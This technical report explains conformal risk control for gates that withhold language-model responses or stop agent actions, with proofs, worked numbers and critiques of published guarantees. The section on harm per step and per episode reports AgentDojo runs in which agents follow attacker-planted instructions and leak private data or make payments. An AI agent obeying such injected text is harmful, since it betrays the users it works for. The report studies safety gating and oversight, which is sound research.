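# Conformal bounds on expected loss: whether they hold on held-out data and whether they change decisions

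## What the bound promises, and the difference between holding and binding

Conformal risk control (CRC) is a statistical method for deciding how cautious an automated system should be. An operator chooses the largest average loss it will accept, and the method uses labelled past cases to find a setting that keeps the expected loss on the next case within that limit. The method works with any predictive model, good or bad. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, but it does assume that past and future cases are alike in a particular sense. Its inventors tried it on tasks such as outlining polyps in medical images, and by 2026 other researchers were using it to decide when an AI agent may act without asking a human.

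### A service with a gate

Suppose a service answers users' requests with a language model. Before the service sends a response, a second model, the scorer, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1. Under a rule called the gate, the service sends the response if its score is at most a threshold τ, and otherwise withholds it or hands the case to a person. A larger τ is more permissive, though in some papers a larger value of the parameter means more caution.

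In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this form for an agent that operates a smartphone. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing. A scorer rates the risk of that action on the current screen, and the action goes ahead only if its score is at most the threshold.

The loss is a number between 0 and a known maximum B that says how bad the outcome of one case is. For the service, the natural choice is 1 if a harmful response reaches the user and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. If h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and s is the risk score, the loss at threshold τ is

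L(τ) = h if s ≤ τ, and 0 if s > τ.

A withheld response has a loss of 0, even if it would have been harmful. Raising τ can only increase the loss or leave it unchanged, because a more permissive gate sends everything that a stricter one sends. Since each loss is 0 or 1, the average loss is the share of requests that end in a harmful response. The budget, α, is the largest expected loss the operator will accept. For example, α = 0.01 allows, on average, one harmful response per hundred requests.

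Setting up and checking such a gate takes three non-overlapping sets of labelled cases. The training fold is used to train the scorer, and the calibration fold is used to set the threshold. The operator then runs the finished gate on the held-out fold, and the average loss there is the realised loss. The guarantee does not depend on the held-out fold, which is used only to check it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calls the calibration fold the "holdout set".

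The separation matters because a scorer usually looks better on cases it has learned from than on new ones, and a threshold tuned to one batch of cases partly fits the chance features of that batch. In an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), an analyst compares two finished models on the calibration cases and keeps the one with smaller errors. The guarantee no longer applies, even though neither model was trained on those cases. Near-copies can also leak between calibration and test data, and are harder to notice. Feng and colleagues split their data by whole tasks and episodes so that a lightly altered calibration case could not appear in the test data.

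### From sets of answers to bounded losses

The method grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the late 1990s for a different problem. They wanted to turn a predictive model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%.

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps the training and calibration data separate. Angelopoulos and Bates explain it with an image classifier and about 500 fresh labelled images. For each image, the analyst computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong. With 500 images and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 451st smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every class whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new image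 is statistically like the other 500, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any rank among the 501, so it falls at or below the cut-off with probability at least 451/501, or just over 90%. The set might contain one class for an easy photograph of a fox squirrel and several for a blurred one.

That argument applies even to a bad classifier. If its scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time but useless. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the guarantee always holds, while the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score. The rest of this report also distinguishes between whether a guarantee holds and whether it is useful.

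Conformal prediction bounds an expected loss, where the loss is 1 if the prediction set misses the right answer and 0 if it contains it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this guarantee to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. In the polyp example, the loss is the fraction of the polyp's pixels that the outline leaves out. A hit-or-miss loss would be a poor fit there, since an outline that misses a few pixels is still useful. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to some losses that can rise as the system grows more cautious.

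For the service, CRC picks the most permissive threshold at which the calibration losses, with one worst-case loss added, still fit the budget. Write τ̂ for that threshold. The guarantee is

E[L(τ̂)] ≤ α,

where L(τ̂) is the loss on a new request and E stands for the expected value. In words: calibrate the gate, let one new request arrive, and the expected loss on that request is no larger than the budget.

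### What the expectation averages over

Both the new request and the calibration fold are random in that formula, because a different sample of past cases would have produced a different τ̂. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024, conference version) states this for the original coverage guarantee, where the probability is over the draw of both the calibration points and the test point. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes it as a probability over "everything that is random".

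The bound guarantees that loss is at most α on average across a long series of hypothetical operators, each of whom gathers a separate calibration fold, sets a threshold from it and faces one new request. A real operator usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of requests. That threshold may be a little too permissive, in which case the operator's long-run loss will exceed the budget without contradicting the theorem. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the coverage from a single calibration fold typically lies between 88% and 92%, which means an error rate of 8% to 12% against a budget of 10%.

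*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) treats this as the key caveat for clinical use, since a good average over calibration draws does not help a hospital whose own draw was unlucky. A high-probability guarantee is stronger and addresses this problem. Under it, the chosen threshold's own expected loss is within budget, except with some small probability δ over the draw of the calibration fold. CRC does not provide this guarantee. It also does not guarantee that the loss on a single batch of new cases will be within budget. A batch can exceed the budget by chance, as Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) note in *G-CARB* about their gate for AI agents.

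The average also covers every kind of request. Suppose a tenth of the service's traffic is in one language, and the scorer is poor at that language. If the gate let through a harmful response to 10% of those requests and to none of the others, it would meet a budget of 1% exactly, even though speakers of that language would face ten times that rate.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on the calibration cases and the new case being exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Someone who saw all the cases shuffled together could then only guess which one was new. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability also allows some kinds of dependence.

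Researchers can satisfy the theorem's assumption by shuffling their data. Yu and colleagues had 984 recorded runs of an AI agent for each of two language models. They randomly assigned 492 runs to calibration and 492 to testing, and repeated the assignment 200 times. The two halves are not independent. If 100 of the runs were harmful and 60 of them landed in the calibration half, exactly 40 would have to land in the testing half. But the theorem requires only that every ordering be equally likely, and shuffling ensures this. It does so only for those 984 runs, not for runs the agent makes later.

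The exchangeability assumption tends to fail after deployment. An operator might calibrate a smartphone agent on one set of apps, in English, and then release it to people who use other apps, a newer version of the operating system and a different language. The new cases now differ systematically from the old ones. Swapping an old case with a new one changes the joint distribution, so the theorem no longer applies. Feng and colleagues list changes in apps, system versions, devices, screen layouts and languages as ones to expect when a phone agent is deployed.

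### Holding and binding

If the cases are exchangeable and the operator has followed the procedure correctly, the operator can report that the service's expected rate of harmful responses is at most α. This does not imply that the gate keeps the rate down.

The bound holds if the expected loss is within budget. The budget is binding if it changes what the system does, meaning the gate would let more cases through under a looser budget. Two quantities help distinguish holding from binding. The ungated loss, μ, is the expected loss if the gate never intervened, and the slack is the budget minus the expected loss incurred with the gate in place.

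Some invented numbers show how these quantities move. Out of every 10,000 requests to the service, 200 would draw a harmful response if nothing were withheld, so μ is 2%. The scorer gives only four different scores:

| Risk score | Requests | Harmful responses among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6,500 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 100 |

To exclude sampling error, we assume the calibration fold is so large that these frequencies are known exactly. The operator then tries three budgets.

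| Budget | Threshold | Requests withheld | Expected loss | Slack (percentage points) | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9 | 0 | 2% | 1 | No |
| 1.2% | 0.6 | 500 | 1% | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9,500 | 0.01% | 0.09 | Yes |

The bound holds in every row.

With a budget of 3%, the gate withholds nothing, so the expected loss is the same as it would be without the gate. Expected harm is at most 3% because the model was already that safe. Any budget of 2% or more would give the same result.

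At a budget of 1.2%, the gate withholds the 500 riskiest responses, which removes half of the harm but also blocks 400 harmless answers. Here the budget affects decisions, as people usually expect a risk guarantee to do. Still, some changes to a binding budget have no effect. Because the scores are coarse, any budget from 1% up to just under 2% gives the same threshold, so tightening it from 1.8% to 1.2% would lower the stated bound without changing which responses are withheld.

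At 0.1%, the service answers only 500 of 10,000 requests. It stops 199 of the 200 harmful responses, along with 9,301 harmless ones. The bound still holds because a refusal adds nothing to the loss. Feng and colleagues remark that a near-zero rate of harm is "trivially possible" for an agent that is kept from acting at all. The theory relies on refusal being available, since Angelopoulos and colleagues and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) both assume that the most cautious setting meets the budget. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the gates stopped almost every run under the strictest budgets and none at the loosest setting for one of the two models. The average loss of the gates calibrated on harm per run stayed within budget throughout.

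An operator cannot tell from the slack alone which of these situations applies. The slack is positive in all three rows, and it is smallest for the service that refuses nearly everyone. A large slack can mean that the model needed no gate, or that the scorer was too coarse to use up the budget.

The bound can fail in any of these situations once the cases stop being exchangeable. If the share of harmful responses doubled to 4% after calibration and the scores did not change, the operator with the 3% budget would still serve everything and would exceed its budget. The operator with the 1.2% budget would still withhold the same 500 requests and might exceed its budget too.

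Holding and binding also require different evidence. The bound concerns expected loss, which an operator can only estimate. The realised loss on a held-out fold may be somewhat above the budget even when the bound holds, or below it when the bound fails. An operator can check whether the budget binds on a given fold by running the gate at τ̂ and counting the cases it withholds.

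## How the threshold is computed and why the bound is true

The threshold τ̂ comes from replaying the calibration fold, and the proof of the bound repeats that calculation, leaving out one case at a time.

### The algorithm

Before opening the calibration fold, the operator fixes the scorer, the rule for labelling harm and a finite list Λ of candidate thresholds. The list must include a setting that stops everything. With scores between 0 and 1, any number below 0 will do. Yu and colleagues used a list of 102 candidates. Given n calibration cases, a maximum loss B and a budget α, the operator then does the following:

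1. Take a candidate τ and work out, for each case i, the loss Lᵢ(τ) that the gate would have incurred at that threshold.
2. Add the n losses together, add B, and divide by n + 1.
3. Repeat this for every candidate, and keep the largest τ for which the result is at most α.

In symbols,

τ̂ = max{τ in Λ : (B + L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α}.

The numerator is the corrected sum. The condition holds exactly when the calibration losses total at most (n + 1)α − B.

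Replaying a case requires knowing what would have happened if the gate had let it through, so the logs have to come from a system that ran without a gate. Replay is easy for single responses, because a response is harmful or harmless whether or not anyone sends it. It is harder for an agent that takes many actions in a row. Yu and colleagues follow each logged run until the gate would have rejected an action, then check whether harm had already occurred. Suppose a run has four actions with risk scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and the third is harmful. At τ = 0.4, the gate stops the run before the second action, so the harm never happens. At τ = 0.5 or above, the third action goes ahead. The loss of this run therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at τ = 0.5, the highest score up to and including the harmful action.

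Yu and colleagues prove that such a replay matches what the gate would do live, as long as the gate does nothing before it stops the run. A gate that first warns the agent or edits its prompt changes the agent's later actions, so the operator would need new runs recorded with those warnings or edits in place.

Feng and colleagues state the same rule for their smartphone agent, but with a supremum over all τ from 0 to 1 instead of a maximum over a finite list. The difference matters when scores tie. If every harmful action scores 0.5, any threshold below 0.5 stops them all. The supremum of the thresholds that fit the budget can then be 0.5, where the gate lets them all through. This cannot happen with a finite list, because the chosen threshold is always one the operator has checked. The original theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues rules out the problem with a continuity condition on the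 loss.

### An example with 499 requests

Suppose the operator of the language-model service has 499 labelled requests in its calibration fold. With the 0-or-1 loss from before, B is 1, and the budget is α = 0.02. Since n + 1 is 500, the corrected sum may be at most 500 × 0.02 = 10. That sum includes the added worst-case loss of 1, so the gate may let through at most 9 harmful responses from the calibration fold.

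Suppose also that 30 of the 499 requests drew a harmful response, a rate of about 6% without a gate. The gate sends every response that scores at or below τ, so the harmful responses that pass are always those with the lowest risk scores. The 9 lowest-scoring ones may pass, and the gate must stop the other 21. If the ninth-lowest harmful score is 0.41, the tenth-lowest is 0.44, and the candidate thresholds run in steps of 0.01, the chosen threshold is 0.43.

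| Candidate τ | Harmful responses served | Corrected sum | Divided by 500 | Within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (stop everything) | 0 | 1 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 3 | 4 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 0.43 | 9 | 10 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.44 | 10 | 11 | 0.022 | No |
| 1.00 (serve everything) | 30 | 31 | 0.062 | No |

If the ninth and tenth harmful responses both scored 0.41, the gate would have to stop both, and only 8 would pass.

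The 469 harmless requests affect the calculation only by adding to n. The rule does not depend on how many of them score above 0.43 and are withheld, so the bound is the same however well the scorer separates harmful responses from harmless ones. If the scorer ranked every harmful response above every harmless one, the service would withhold no harmless answers. If the scores were random, stopping 21 of the 30 harmful responses would also stop about 70% of the harmless ones, or some 330 answers.

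### Why the operator adds one worst-case loss

The guarantee is about a new request, whose loss the operator cannot see. If the operator could see it, they would look for the largest threshold at which all 500 losses, the 499 old ones and the new one, total at most 10. Instead, they assume that the new loss is the maximum possible. Any threshold that keeps the total within 10 under this assumption also does so with the real loss, which can't be higher. *Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as adding a dummy example with the maximum loss.

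The effect of the correction depends on the budget and the number of calibration cases. In the example, it removes one of the ten losses that fit within the budget. With a budget of 10%, it would remove one of fifty. With only 99 calibration cases and a budget of 2%, it would remove one of two, and if the budget α is below B/(n + 1), no threshold qualifies. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) calls the correction negligible for moderately sized samples. It notes that the CRC threshold often differs little from one chosen by FROC analysis, which plots the share of nodules found against the number of false alarms, and presents the formal guarantee as CRC's main advantage. That seems right for budgets of around 10%, but for the small budgets an operator might want for serious harm, the correction can remove a large share of the allowed losses.

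For a hit-or-miss loss, the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. For the image classifier with 500 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the corrected sum may be at most 501 × 0.1 = 50.1, so at most 49 images may have their true class outside the prediction set. The cut-off is therefore the 451st smallest score, as in the ranking argument.

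An operator who wants a high-probability guarantee can keep the replay and change only the test that each threshold must pass, replacing the corrected average with an upper confidence bound, a number that the true expected loss exceeds with probability at most δ. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules on a monitor that reads a language model's output as it is generated and raises an alarm when a safety signal drops too low. In the paper's main experiments, the loss is a false alarm on a safe output, so the budget limits false alarms but not missed harm. On mathematics problems, both rules kept false alarms within budget, and the less cautious CRC threshold caught more of the wrong answers. In the example with 499 requests, with δ = 10% and independent cases, an exact binomial bound would let at most 5 harmful calibration responses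 through, compared with 9 under CRC.

### The proof

The shortest proof is a lemma in the appendix of the paper by Yu and colleagues. It treats each of the n + 1 cases in turn as the new one.

If the new request were also labelled, there would be n + 1 labelled cases. For each case i, τ₋ᵢ is the threshold the algorithm computes from the other n cases. When case i is the new request, τ₋ᵢ is τ̂, the threshold the operator actually uses.

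Each of these thresholds exists if α is at least B/(n + 1). The safe setting stops everything, so every loss is 0 and the corrected sum is B, which is within the budget for any such α.

Next comes the maximum loss B. Because τ₋ᵢ passed the test on the other n cases, B plus their losses is at most (n + 1)α. The loss of case i itself is no more than B. Putting that loss in place of B can only lower the sum, so for each i

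L₁(τ₋ᵢ) + L₂(τ₋ᵢ) + … + Lₙ₊₁(τ₋ᵢ) ≤ (n + 1)α.

This inequality evaluates all the cases at one threshold. The proof needs a total in which each case has the threshold chosen without it, and this is where monotone loss comes in. Let τ* be the largest candidate at which the losses of all n + 1 cases total at most (n + 1)α. Every τ₋ᵢ meets that condition, so none of them is larger than τ*. Since the loss never falls as the threshold rises, Lᵢ(τ₋ᵢ) is at most Lᵢ(τ*). Adding up over the cases gives

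L₁(τ₋₁) + L₂(τ₋₂) + … + Lₙ₊₁(τ₋₍ₙ₊₁₎) ≤ L₁(τ*) + … + Lₙ₊₁(τ*) ≤ (n + 1)α.

The argument so far does not use probability. The inequality holds for any n + 1 cases, including ones an adversary picked.

If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new request's expected loss E[Lₙ₊₁(τ̂)] equals E[Lᵢ(τ₋ᵢ)], the expected loss on case i when that case is left out, for every i. It therefore equals the average of all n + 1 of these expectations, which is at most α, and this proves the bound. The equality also relies on the operator treating all the cases alike. The algorithm only adds up losses, so the order of the calibration cases doesn't affect it, and the operator fixed the scorer and the labelling rule in advance, so they are the same for old and new cases.

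In the running example, suppose that the new request also draws a harmful response, which makes 31 harmful cases among 500, all with different scores. Suppose too that the candidate thresholds are spaced finely enough to separate the scores. Each of the 500 cases is left out in turn. If the left-out case is one of the ten lowest-scoring harmful ones, the other nine remain in the calibration fold, the threshold is just below the eleventh-lowest harmful score, and the left-out case passes. If it is any other harmful case, all ten remain, the threshold is just below the tenth-lowest harmful score, and the gate stops the left-out case. A harmless case never has a loss. The gate therefore lets a harmful response through in exactly 10 of the 500 turns, a rate of 0.02, which is the whole budget. With ties, coarse candidates or fewer than ten harmful cases, the rate would be lower.

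The parts of a single case, such as the actions in an agent's run, can depend on one another in any way, as long as whole cases are exchangeable.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows separately that stability and exchangeability are enough for a bound, and that monotone loss is one way to get stability. A procedure is β-stable if the average loss when each case faces a threshold chosen from the other n cases exceeds the average loss at a single threshold chosen from all n + 1 cases by at most β in expectation. Monotone loss gives β = 0. For other losses β may be positive, and the operator has to subtract it from the budget.

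*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* shows that the leave-one-out total also gives an exact test of validity. A rule that ignores the order of its calibration cases is valid for every exchangeable source of data if and only if the leave-one-out total is at most (n + 1)α for every possible set of n + 1 cases. The "only if" part holds because, if the total exceeds (n + 1)α for some set, shuffling that set at random and treating the last case as the new one gives exchangeable data on which the rule's expected loss is above α.

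Leaving out the worst-case loss can put the expected loss over budget. Suppose an operator has 500 calibration requests and only keeps their average loss within 2%, which lets ten harmful responses through. Suppose also that, with the new request included, at least eleven of the 501 cases are harmful and their scores all differ. By the same counting as before, eleven of them pass when each takes its turn as the new request, so the expected loss is 11/501, or about 2.2%. With the correction, the gate lets nine through, and the expected loss is 10/501, just under 2%. The uncorrected rule goes over budget by only a small amount, and for some sample sizes it doesn't go over at all. With 499 requests, it also allows only nine, because 2% of 499 is 9.98.

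### The bound for a fixed set of cases

Yu and colleagues derive a version of the bound that applies to the realised loss on the held-out fold, for researchers who test a gate by shuffling one fixed collection of cases.

Let the shuffle put n cases in the calibration fold and m in the held-out fold, with every assignment equally likely. Pick any one position in the held-out fold. The case that lands there and the n calibration cases are n + 1 cases in random order, so they are exchangeable, and the expected loss at that position is at most α. The same is true of each of the other positions. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even though all m losses here depend on the same threshold. So

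E[average loss on the held-out fold at τ̂] ≤ α,

provided again that α is at least B/(n + 1). The expectation is over the shuffle and nothing else. The collection itself can come from anywhere, since the proof takes its cases and their losses as given.

In the running example, the operator randomly splits 998 requests, 60 of them harmful with distinct scores, into two folds of 499. On nearly every split, the gate lets exactly 9 harmful responses through on the calibration fold, a rate of 1.8%. On the held-out fold it lets through about 10 on average, a rate of 2%. The held-out rate is expected to be slightly higher because the operator chose the threshold to fit the calibration fold, and the worst-case loss in the corrected sum makes up for this difference. On a single split, the held-out count can be well above or below 10.

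The argument requires the shuffle to move cases individually. In one set of constructed tests, Yu and colleagues kept related runs together, so they treat those results as descriptive only, because the corollary does not cover them. One could instead count each group of related runs as one case and use the group's average loss. The bound then applies to groups, but n is the number of groups, which may be much smaller than the number of runs.

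### Using every case for both training and calibration

An operator cannot train the scorer on cases it puts in the calibration fold, which is a problem when it has few labelled cases. Cohen and colleagues propose a cross-validated version of CRC that uses all the cases for both training and calibration.

The operator divides N cases into K folds of equal size and trains K scorers, each on all the folds but one. Each case gets its risk score from the scorer that did not train on it. For each candidate threshold, the operator computes the average loss in each fold, sums the K averages, adds B, and divides by K + 1. As before, the operator keeps the most permissive threshold for which the result is at most α.

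Each new case now has K scorers, and the method combines them cautiously. Cohen and colleagues' final prediction set contains every answer that at least one of the K models would include. The equivalent for a gate is to send a response only if all K scorers score it at or below the threshold.

The proof follows the leave-one-out argument, with folds in place of cases. It adds a hypothetical fold of N/K new cases, making K + 1 folds in all, and leaves out two folds at a time, so each scorer still trains on K − 1 folds. The divisor is therefore K + 1, and the correction is larger because the operator has to assume the maximum loss for a whole hypothetical fold instead of a single case.

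With a small budget this is a serious cost. The theorem requires K to be at least B/α − 1 when the smallest possible loss is 0, which comes to 49 folds for a budget of 2%. Even that is barely enough. For 500 labelled requests and the same 0-or-1 loss as before, the arithmetic works out like this:

| Folds (K) | Requests per fold | Harmful responses that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
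| 250 | 2 | 8 |
| 500 | 1 | 9 |

To get back to the nine that ordinary CRC allows, the operator would have to train 500 scorers and run all of them on every new request.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic problems. In the first, a linear model predicted 30 numbers from 50 inputs, with a budget of 10%. Both versions of CRC kept the loss within budget, and the cross-validated version gave smaller prediction sets, especially when data were scarce. They thought 20 folds gave a good balance between set size and computation. In the second, a neural network predicted the times of the next six events in a sequence, with a budget of one miss in six. The cross-validated version, now with one fold per case, again gave narrower intervals. These results are encouraging, but both budgets are loose, and 20 folds would not satisfy the theorem with a budget of 2%.

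The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. Ordinary CRC keeps the expected loss within the chosen limit for any scorer the operator has trained. The cross-validated bound averages over the training data too, so it is less informative about the particular scorers in use. It also requires a training method whose result does not depend on the order of the examples, such as gradient descent on the full dataset.

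With one fold per case and a hit-or-miss loss, the cautious way of combining the models becomes the jackknife-minmax, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) had described for prediction intervals in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*. They prove that it keeps the miss rate within α but find it "generally too conservative" in practice. Their preferred method, the jackknife+, gives narrower intervals and a miss rate that is usually close to α, though without further assumptions they can prove only that the rate is at most 2α. Cohen and colleagues suggest building on the jackknife+ as future work.

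Many gates need no labelled cases for training. If the service uses a moderation model that another company has already trained, all of its own labelled cases can go into the calibration fold, and cross-validation offers no benefit. Cross-validation is most useful to an operator who must train a scorer from a few hundred cases, can accept a budget nearer 10% than 2%, and can run every scorer on each request.

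## Which loss is bounded: units, denominators and labels

The proof works for any loss that stays between 0 and B and never falls as the gate becomes more permissive, even if that loss doesn't measure what the operator cares about. If an operator defined the loss as 0 for every case, CRC would open the gate completely and the bound would still be true. Real mistakes of this kind are harder to spot, and come from the unit in which the operator counts harm, the cases it includes in the denominator, and the labels that mark which cases were harmful.

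### Harm per step and harm per episode

An agent may take many actions to finish one task, so an operator can count harm per action or per task. Yu and colleagues compared the two on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary job, such as paying a bill, while the text it reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker. They used 984 recorded runs, or episodes, from each of two fairly small language models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B.

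Each episode has a harm ledger, a record of the harmful events that occur before the gate stops the agent. It covers privacy leaks, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions such as messages, and security events. A planted instruction counts once the agent has read it and a matching tool call has succeeded. A leak counts when a marker string from a private source appears in an outgoing message or payment. Reading private data does not count by itself, and neither does an action that the gate rejects. The episode loss is 1 if the ledger contains any event, even if the agent later repairs the damage, and 0 otherwise. Without a gate, 130 of the Qwen2.5 episodes and 221 of the Qwen3 episodes had a loss of 1.

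For comparison, Yu and colleagues calibrated a second gate on the step rate, which is a harm indicator (1 if harm occurred, 0 if not) divided by the number of actions the gate allowed. This rate can fall as the gate becomes more permissive. If the second action is harmful, stopping right after it gives 1/2, while allowing ten actions gives 1/10. CRC requires a loss that never falls as the gate becomes more permissive, so at each threshold they used the highest rate reached at that threshold or any stricter one.

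The table gives the average held-out results of the step-rate gate over the 200 random splits.

| Model | Budget | Harm per step | Harm per episode | Harm per episode, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The step rate is within budget in every row, but in three of the four the gate prevented no measurable harm. This happened even with short episodes. For Qwen2.5, the 2.7% step rate is about a fifth of the 13.3% episode rate, so a typical harmful episode had only about five actions.

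Longer episodes make the dilution worse, and Yu and colleagues prove that a budget on the step rate puts no useful limit on the expected episode loss. Suppose the budget is α and each episode has K actions, where K is at least 1/α. In a share p of the episodes, the last action is harmful, and no other action is harmful in any episode. A gate that stops before the last action incurs no harm. A gate that never stops has a step rate of 1/K in the harmful episodes, which is at most α, and 0 in the rest. Every episode is therefore within budget at every threshold, but the expected episode loss with the gate fully open is p.

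Suppose the budget is 5%, each episode has 20 actions, and 30% of episodes end in a leak. About 150 of 499 calibration episodes would then be harmful, each with a step rate of 1/20, for a total of about 7.5. CRC's correction adds 1, which brings the sum to about 8.5, below the limit of 25. CRC would open the gate completely, and the agent would leak data in 30% of its episodes.

In the AgentDojo comparison, the step-rate gate scored each action without using the earlier ones, while the gates calibrated on episode loss also used records from earlier in the run. The poorer scorer may therefore explain part of the gap between them. For Qwen2.5, the choice of unit, step or episode, probably explains most of the gap. Letting every episode run to its end gives a step rate of about 2.7% at most, so a step budget of 5% or 10% gives little reason to stop the agent, whichever scorer is used.

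An episode can also be too small or too coarse a unit. Under a budget of 1% per episode, someone who gives an agent 200 tasks a year could expect up to two harmful episodes a year. Because the loss for each episode is 0 or 1, a second harmful event in the same episode does not increase it. The ledger listed 169 events in the 130 harmful Qwen2.5 episodes, but they count as a total loss of 130.

### Harm per request and harm per response sent

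For the language-model service, the loss counts harmful responses that reach users, and CRC averages it over all requests, including those the service withholds. A user who has just received a response may care about a different number, the share of harmful responses among those sent. The two are related by

P(harmful | sent) = P(harmful and sent) / P(sent).

If the gate sends a share c of responses, a budget of α per request guarantees only that the rate per response sent is at most α/c. At c = 5%, that limit is 20 times the budget.

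The next table compares the scorer from the earlier example with one that assigns scores at random. Both score the same service's 10,000 requests, 200 of which would draw a harmful response.

| Responses sent | Useful scorer: harm per request | Useful scorer: harm per response sent | Random scorer: harm per request | Random scorer: harm per response sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
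| 9,500 | 1% | 1.05% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 7,000 | 0.4% | 0.57% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

With the random scorer, the service can meet a budget of 0.1% by refusing 95% of requests, but each response it sends is as likely to be harmful as before.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the two quantities marginal and selective deployment risk. They recommend marginal risk when the total harm allowed is fixed, because a limit of α per request means at most αm expected harm over m requests. Selective risk suits an operator who wants to deploy only low-risk cases. It also has a loophole, because adding easy, harmless traffic lowers the rate without preventing any harm. If 10 of 500 responses are harmful, sending 500 more harmless ones halves the rate from 2% to 1%.

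Plain CRC controls harm per request. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use it to decide when a system should hand over from a primary model to a more cautious guardian, while limiting how often factual errors or safety violations occur over the long run. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) bounds the error rate over all queries when a system chooses between a faster model and a slower one that reasons at length. Every query in that setting gets an answer, so the error rate per query equals the error rate per answer, and the two differ only when a system can withhold answers.

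Controlling harm per response sent is harder because the number of responses sent varies with the threshold and the sample. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives this as the reason plain CRC avoids the ratio of harm to responses sent. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that selecting cases can also destroy the exchangeability between old and new cases. The ratio is also not monotone, because a more permissive gate may lower it by adding mostly harmless responses.

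*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for choosing the threshold at which a question-answering system accepts an answer. For each threshold, the rule adds one to the number of wrong answers among the accepted calibration answers and divides by the number accepted. It then picks the most permissive threshold at which the result is at most α. The paper's theorem states that, for any exchangeable data, the probability of error given that the system accepts an answer is then at most α.

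The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a model gets 12% of questions wrong, the uncertainty scores are random, and the budget is 10%. There is about a 28% chance that the ten calibration answers with the lowest scores are all correct, in which case the rule can accept answers because (0 + 1)/10 is 10%. Since the scores carry no information, 12% of the answers it accepts are wrong, as they would be under any other rule that accepts answers on such data. The proof wrongly assumes that the new case has the same expected contribution as the calibration cases, although only the calibration cases helped to set the threshold. CRC's proof handles this step by using a monotone loss, which this theorem doesn't have.

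The rule still did well in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, which had informative scores and thousands of calibration questions. With a 5% budget on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one model's accepted answers were wrong 4.97% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the rule works on similar data, but it does not guarantee that the rule works on all data.

A sound guarantee has to allow for the chance that the system should accept nothing. Bai and Jin do this by counting a batch with no deployed cases as zero in their selective risk. With a high-probability guarantee on the error rate among accepted cases, a threshold that accepts nothing counts as a success.

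Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, aim for a high-probability guarantee on the failure rate when questions go to a cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, instead of GPT-4. A failure is a question that Mixtral gets wrong and GPT-4 gets right. For each threshold, they compute an upper confidence bound on the failure rate among questions sent to Mixtral, and they use the most permissive threshold that passes.

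The threshold search that Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* gives weaker protection than the stated δ implies. They justify it with fixed-sequence testing, which must stop at the first threshold that fails. But their search starts at the most permissive threshold and continues past failures until a threshold passes, so each threshold it tries is another chance to pass by luck. Starting at the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure would fix this, and Uddin and Bauer mention such a version.

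Their results also show how much the denominator can matter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the budget was 30%. The gate sent 36.7% of the test questions to the cheap model, and 28.0% of those were failures, or 10.3% of all questions. Sending every question to the cheap model gives a failure rate of 35.4%, so if the 30% budget had applied to all questions, a gate choosing at random could have sent about 85% of them to that model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gate sent 90.3% of questions to the cheap model, so the two rates were close, at 19.1% of the questions sent and 17.2% of all questions.

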